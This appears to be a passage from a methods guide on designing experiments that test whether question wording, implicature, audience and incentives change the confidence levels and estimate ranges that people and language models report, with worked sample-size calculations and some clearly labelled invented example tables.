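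The tests also differ from a confidence question because they describe two other people talking and ask what one of them meant. In a confidence question, the model is the one being spoken to, it isn't asked to interpret anything, and the supposed implicature is about what kind of answer would be useful. A model could therefore pass the tests but never apply the same skill when asked for a 90% range.

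Some evidence suggests that models don't fully use this skill. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, found that people rated models' responses as more relevant when the prompt stated the user's implied intent. If the models had already acted fully on that intent, stating it should have made little difference. But the prompts also gave other guidance, which may explain part of the improvement.

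Failing such a test doesn't rule out a wording effect either, since a model may reproduce people's narrow ranges without being able to explain why people give them. So the researcher has to test the confidence reports themselves.

### Comparing two wordings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether "confidence" gets higher numbers than "probability". The two questions should differ in that word and nothing else:

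- "State your probability, from 0% to 100%, that the answer is correct."
- "State your confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the answer is correct."

Any change to a sentence can move the answers a little, so the researcher should test both words in several sentence patterns, such as "From 0% to 100%, what is your ___ that the answer is right?" If the word matters, the difference should have roughly the same size and direction in every pattern.

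Here are two invented results with four patterns. Each number is how many points higher the average answer was with "confidence".

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent result | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| Inconsistent result | 9 | −2 | 6 | −1 | 3 | −5.5 to 11.5 |

The average is three points in both rows, but only the first row is much evidence that the word matters. A researcher who tried only the first pattern would have reported five points for one row and nine for the other. Asking more questions with the same pattern wouldn't have revealed the problem.

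Respondents should commit to an answer before they see the confidence question. Otherwise its wording might change their answer, and the researcher would be comparing confidence in different answers. With a model, the researcher can generate one answer to each question, copy the conversation, and add a different confidence question to each copy. The answer should appear in the same speaker's turn in every copy, since models are more confident in answers that seem to be their own. With people, an online form can lock the answer before it shows the confidence question.

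If the answer is fixed before the confidence question is asked, the experiment can't detect wording that would have changed the answer. Detecting that takes a separate experiment that asks the confidence question first and uses token probabilities as a second measure. Ranges need a different method because the range is itself the answer, so it can't be fixed beforehand. Fixing a best guess instead isn't a safe substitute, because writing one down may change the range.

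People and models should get the same questions. A model can answer both versions of a question in separate conversations without remembering the first. A person who sees both will notice, so each person should see half the questions with one word and half with the other, and the next person should see the halves swapped. The questions also need to be hard enough for both people and models, because a change in wording can hardly raise a model's confidence if it already reports 95% for every answer.

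Researchers should decide in advance how to score the replies. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave four older models the same items about implied meaning and determined their choices in five ways, including reading their free-form replies, comparing the probabilities of the full options, and comparing the probabilities of labels such as "A" and "B". The method that gave the highest accuracy varied with the model and the kind of item. A researcher who tries all five and reports the best one can easily find an effect that isn't there, so Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest registering the analysis beforehand.

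### How many questions to ask

The analysis should begin with a subtraction. For each question, the researcher takes the confidence under one wording minus the confidence under the other, then averages these differences. The standard error, which shows how far that average is likely to be off by chance, is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. With 200 questions and a standard deviation of 15 points, it is 15 / 14.1, or about 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval then extends about two points either side of the average. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of three points about four times in five. To halve the standard error, the researcher would need 800 questions.

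Using the same questions for both wordings greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because it removes differences in question difficulty from the comparison. Suppose confidence varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each wording had its own 200 questions, the standard error of the difference in average confidence would be 2 points. Reducing it to 1.1 points would take about 700 questions per wording.

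Some of the 15 points may come from a model giving different answers to the same prompt. When Jhang repeated a prompt word for word, Qwen3-8B's two answers differed by 9.6 points on average. If such differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 12 points. Because variances add, real variation between questions would then have a standard deviation of only about 9 points (12² + 9² = 15²). Asking each version five times and averaging the answers would reduce the total standard deviation from 15 to about 10.5 points, and the standard error to 0.7.

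With human respondents, the researcher also has to allow for differences between people. If the wording effect has a standard deviation of 8 points across people and 64 people take part, this variation contributes a standard error of 1 point. Combined with the 1.1 points from the questions, this gives a total standard error of about 1.5 points. Adding questions won't reduce the 1 point that comes from variation between people.

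### Canceling the implicature

After establishing a wording effect, a researcher can test whether it comes from an implicature by adding a sentence that cancels the implicature, such as "A wide range is welcome." If people had narrowed their ranges because they thought the questioner wanted a narrow one, they should now give wider ranges.

But a respondent might also treat that sentence as an instruction to widen any range, regardless of why it was narrow. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher can add the sentence to two formats, only one of which is supposed to carry the implicature. The first row of the table below is Soll and Klayman's result for 80% ranges, and the other rows are invented.

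| | Interval question | Separate limits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 39% | 57% | 18 points |
| Sentence added, if an implicature caused the whole gap | 55% | 57% | 2 points |
| Sentence added, if respondents just widen everything | 49% | 67% | 18 points |

Hit rates for the interval question rise in both invented rows, so the test is whether the gap shrinks. Measuring a change in the gap takes more data than measuring the gap itself. If the differences in the confidence experiment had a standard deviation of 15 points both with and without an added sentence, the standard error would be 1.5 points for the change in the difference, compared with 1.1 for a single difference.

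A better sentence might be "A computer program picked the wording of this question at random." It removes any reason to read meaning into the choice of words, without giving respondents a reason to widen their ranges. Similar statements have worked before. An exact price lost its special influence when people thought a program had calculated it, and the boxes on the television questionnaire lost theirs when people heard that the study was a trial of the boxes. But if people give narrow ranges out of habit, without thinking about the questioner, the sentence may have no effect, even if the habit began as a way of being helpful.

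Models may also fail to take the canceling sentence into account. In the telephone conversations, a later remark sometimes undercut what an earlier one had implied. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted a success whenever the person or model then judged the implied claim less probable. People succeeded 92% of the time, the best model 84%, and GPT-5.4 only 32%. When the later remark was irrelevant, GPT-5.4 left its original judgment unchanged 96% of the time.

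This result may overstate how firmly GPT-5.4 keeps its views. The researchers estimated its probabilities from ten replies per item, so they could easily miss a small drop. If all ten replies rejected the implied claim at the start, the estimated probability of that claim couldn't fall any further. The standard for keeping a view was also looser, because the model's probability only had to stay on the same side of 50%.

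Still, if the canceling sentence has no effect on a model's ranges, the researcher should check that the model understood it, for example by asking in a separate conversation what kind of range the questioner wants. The researcher should also test an irrelevant sentence of similar length for comparison, because even a remark about a toaster raised some models' confidence.

### Changing the audience

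An implicature depends on what the listener thinks the speaker wants, so it should change with the speaker. *Telling what they want to know* describes an experiment in which students explained why people had committed mass murders. The questionnaire identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist, and the students tailored their explanations to the researcher's interests.

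A researcher studying ranges could tell some respondents that their answers will go to a manager who must plan a delivery, and others that their answers will go to a statistician who will count how many ranges contain the truth. The question, including the nominal level, should stay the same. The pragmatic account predicts narrower ranges for the manager. Asking for a best guess, in a separate group if necessary, would also help. If guesses for the statistician are more accurate, people may have thought harder for that audience, and their beliefs may have changed along with their ranges.

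An implicature should also have less effect when it is irrelevant to the task. Zhang and Schwarz told people that the fifth-ranked player in a basketball league had a shooting percentage of either 50% or 50.2%, then asked them to estimate another player's. For the eighth-ranked player, the average estimate was 41.0% after the round number and 47.3% after the exact one. For the player ranked 108th, the averages were 32.0% and 27.9%, which were not reliably different. If exact numbers made people think on a finer scale, the exact number should have raised both estimates. People seem instead to have thought that the decimal place was relevant only to players ranked close to the fifth.

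A test is most useful when two explanations predict opposite results. In the earlier experiments by Zhang and Schwarz, units that gave larger numbers made people expect a shorter delay for the new car and think an early end to the power cut less likely. If large numbers simply pulled estimates upward, that could explain the power cut result, but people should have expected a longer delay for the car.

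### Rewarding calibrated ranges

If people narrow their ranges to be useful, they should do it less when they are paid to be calibrated. This payment is hard to design, because respondents can earn a bonus for the right overall hit rate by mixing enormous ranges with tiny ones. Suppose the researcher asks for ten 80% ranges and pays when exactly eight contain the truth. A respondent who gives eight enormous ranges and two tiny ones will always earn the bonus, while a perfectly calibrated respondent who answers honestly will earn it only 30% of the time.

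Scoring each range separately by its width and the size of any miss, as the Winkler score does, prevents this trick. But the score then depends on the units. On a linear scale, a range of 200 to 260 million for a population adds 60 million points to the penalty, while a 40-year range for Darwin's birth adds 40. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* recommends using logarithms, which make the penalty for width depend on the ratio between the limits. A range whose top is twice its bottom then gets the same width penalty whether it is in dozens or millions. Dates are an exception and need the linear version, because 1840 is only about 2% more than 1800. Respondents also have to understand their scores. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) presents two rules for ranges, "Distance" and "Order of magnitude", designed with user testing for people practicing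 calibration.

Even a sound scoring rule may give people only a weak incentive to report honestly. Under the earlier scheme for 80% ranges, the Darwin respondent's honest range of 1800 to 1840 has an expected penalty of about 55 points. If she gives 1805 to 1835 instead, her range is a quarter narrower and the expected penalty rises only to 58. She may accept the extra three points to sound better informed. A null result might therefore mean only that the incentive was too weak.

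In *Overconfident for real?*, Krawczyk (2011) paid some people under a rule with different penalties for missing on each side, so that honest limits were the best answer. People paid this way gave wider ranges with a higher hit rate than people who weren't, and the payment helped more than feedback or an explicit warning. Krawczyk concludes that ranges are narrow partly because people don't put in enough mental effort. The pragmatic account predicts the same result, because the payment gives people a reason to stop being informative. If effort was the cause, the paid group should also have made more accurate best guesses or centred their ranges closer to the truth.

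*Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022) found that prizes for accurate predictions did not make bridge players' predictions more accurate. At four tournaments in Warsaw, 190 players gave 2,318 probabilities that the side playing a hand would win as many tricks as it had promised. At two of the tournaments, prizes depended on players' Brier scores. The players were badly calibrated. When they were certain or nearly certain of success, it happened only about 75% of the time, and when they thought it impossible or very unlikely, it still happened about 40% of the time.

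The pragmatic account predicts both results, because under it people trade accuracy for informativeness when they give ranges but not when they give probabilities. But the bridge experiment was a weak test. Only three players at each tournament received a prize, the most they could win was 200 złoty, and players knew only that the prize would depend on accuracy. Each tournament also had its own hands, so the experiment effectively compared two tournaments with two others. Krawczyk and Wilamowski describe mixed results from other studies, including one in which Americans became more overconfident when they had to bet on their answers.

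A fairer test would draw people from the same pool and use the same quantities for both formats. Some people would give ranges and others would judge the probability that a given range contains the true value, with and without payment. The pragmatic account predicts that payment will change the ranges more than the probabilities.

A researcher can't pay a model, but can describe the scoring rule in the prompt. If the model then gives wider ranges, this shows that it can follow the rule, but not that it had been narrowing its ranges to please anyone.

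### What each cause predicts

The table shows what each explanation of a wording effect on ranges predicts for these tests. The gap is the difference in width between the ranges given under two wordings.

| Cause | Respondents hear that the wording was random | Audience changes | Payment for calibration | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | Gap shrinks | Ranges suit the audience | Gap shrinks | Width changes but the middle stays put |
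| Random error | No change | No change | Less scatter, if people take more care | Gap is no larger than between repeats of one wording |
| Memory sampling | No change | Little change | Little change, unless people search their memories for longer | Middle moves too, and ranges improve when people recall more cases |
| Number habits | No change | No change | Little change | Same few numbers keep appearing, even when the scale or unit changes |

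Several causes can operate at once, so a real experiment will seldom match one row exactly. For example, asking for separate limits might widen ranges and move their middles closer to the truth, and adding the random-wording sentence might then remove some of the extra width without moving the middles. The researcher could attribute the width that the sentence removed to an implicature and the rest to what the second question brought to mind.

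An unthinking habit of being informative would look like an implicature in the last column, but the random-wording sentence might not affect it. Payment is the better test for this habit, provided people are paid enough to override it.

### Common faults

The most common fault is to change the answer options along with the wording. Zhang and Coston's comparison of percentages with categories and Xia and colleagues' "certainty" prompt both have this fault, so the effect of the wording can't be isolated in either.

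Researchers can also easily compare ranges with different nominal levels by accident. They might ask one group for a 90% range and another for two limits, each with 90% certainty. The two limits leave out 10% at each end, so they make an 80% range. For a 90% range, each limit needs 95% certainty. The Darwin respondent, answering honestly, would give 1794 to 1846 in the first group and 1800 to 1840 in the second. Her first range is about 30% wider, which could hide the fact that people give wider ranges when asked for each limit separately.

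Another mistake is to report only correlations or a single summary such as the robustness score, because neither shows which wording gets higher numbers. The report should give the average difference with its confidence interval, how much the difference varied between questions, and the calibration under each wording.

Researchers also tend to treat an effect that is significant in one condition but not in another as proof that the conditions differ. In the study of the delayed car, the unit had a significant effect with one source and not with the other, but the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant. Trying many wordings further raises the risk of a false positive. If ten pairs of wordings have no effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 40%.

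Finally, a test of one model shows only what that model does. A researcher who had tried Jhang's request for five estimates only on OLMo-2 would have advised against it, although it showed no drawback on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking either model more questions wouldn't have revealed this difference.
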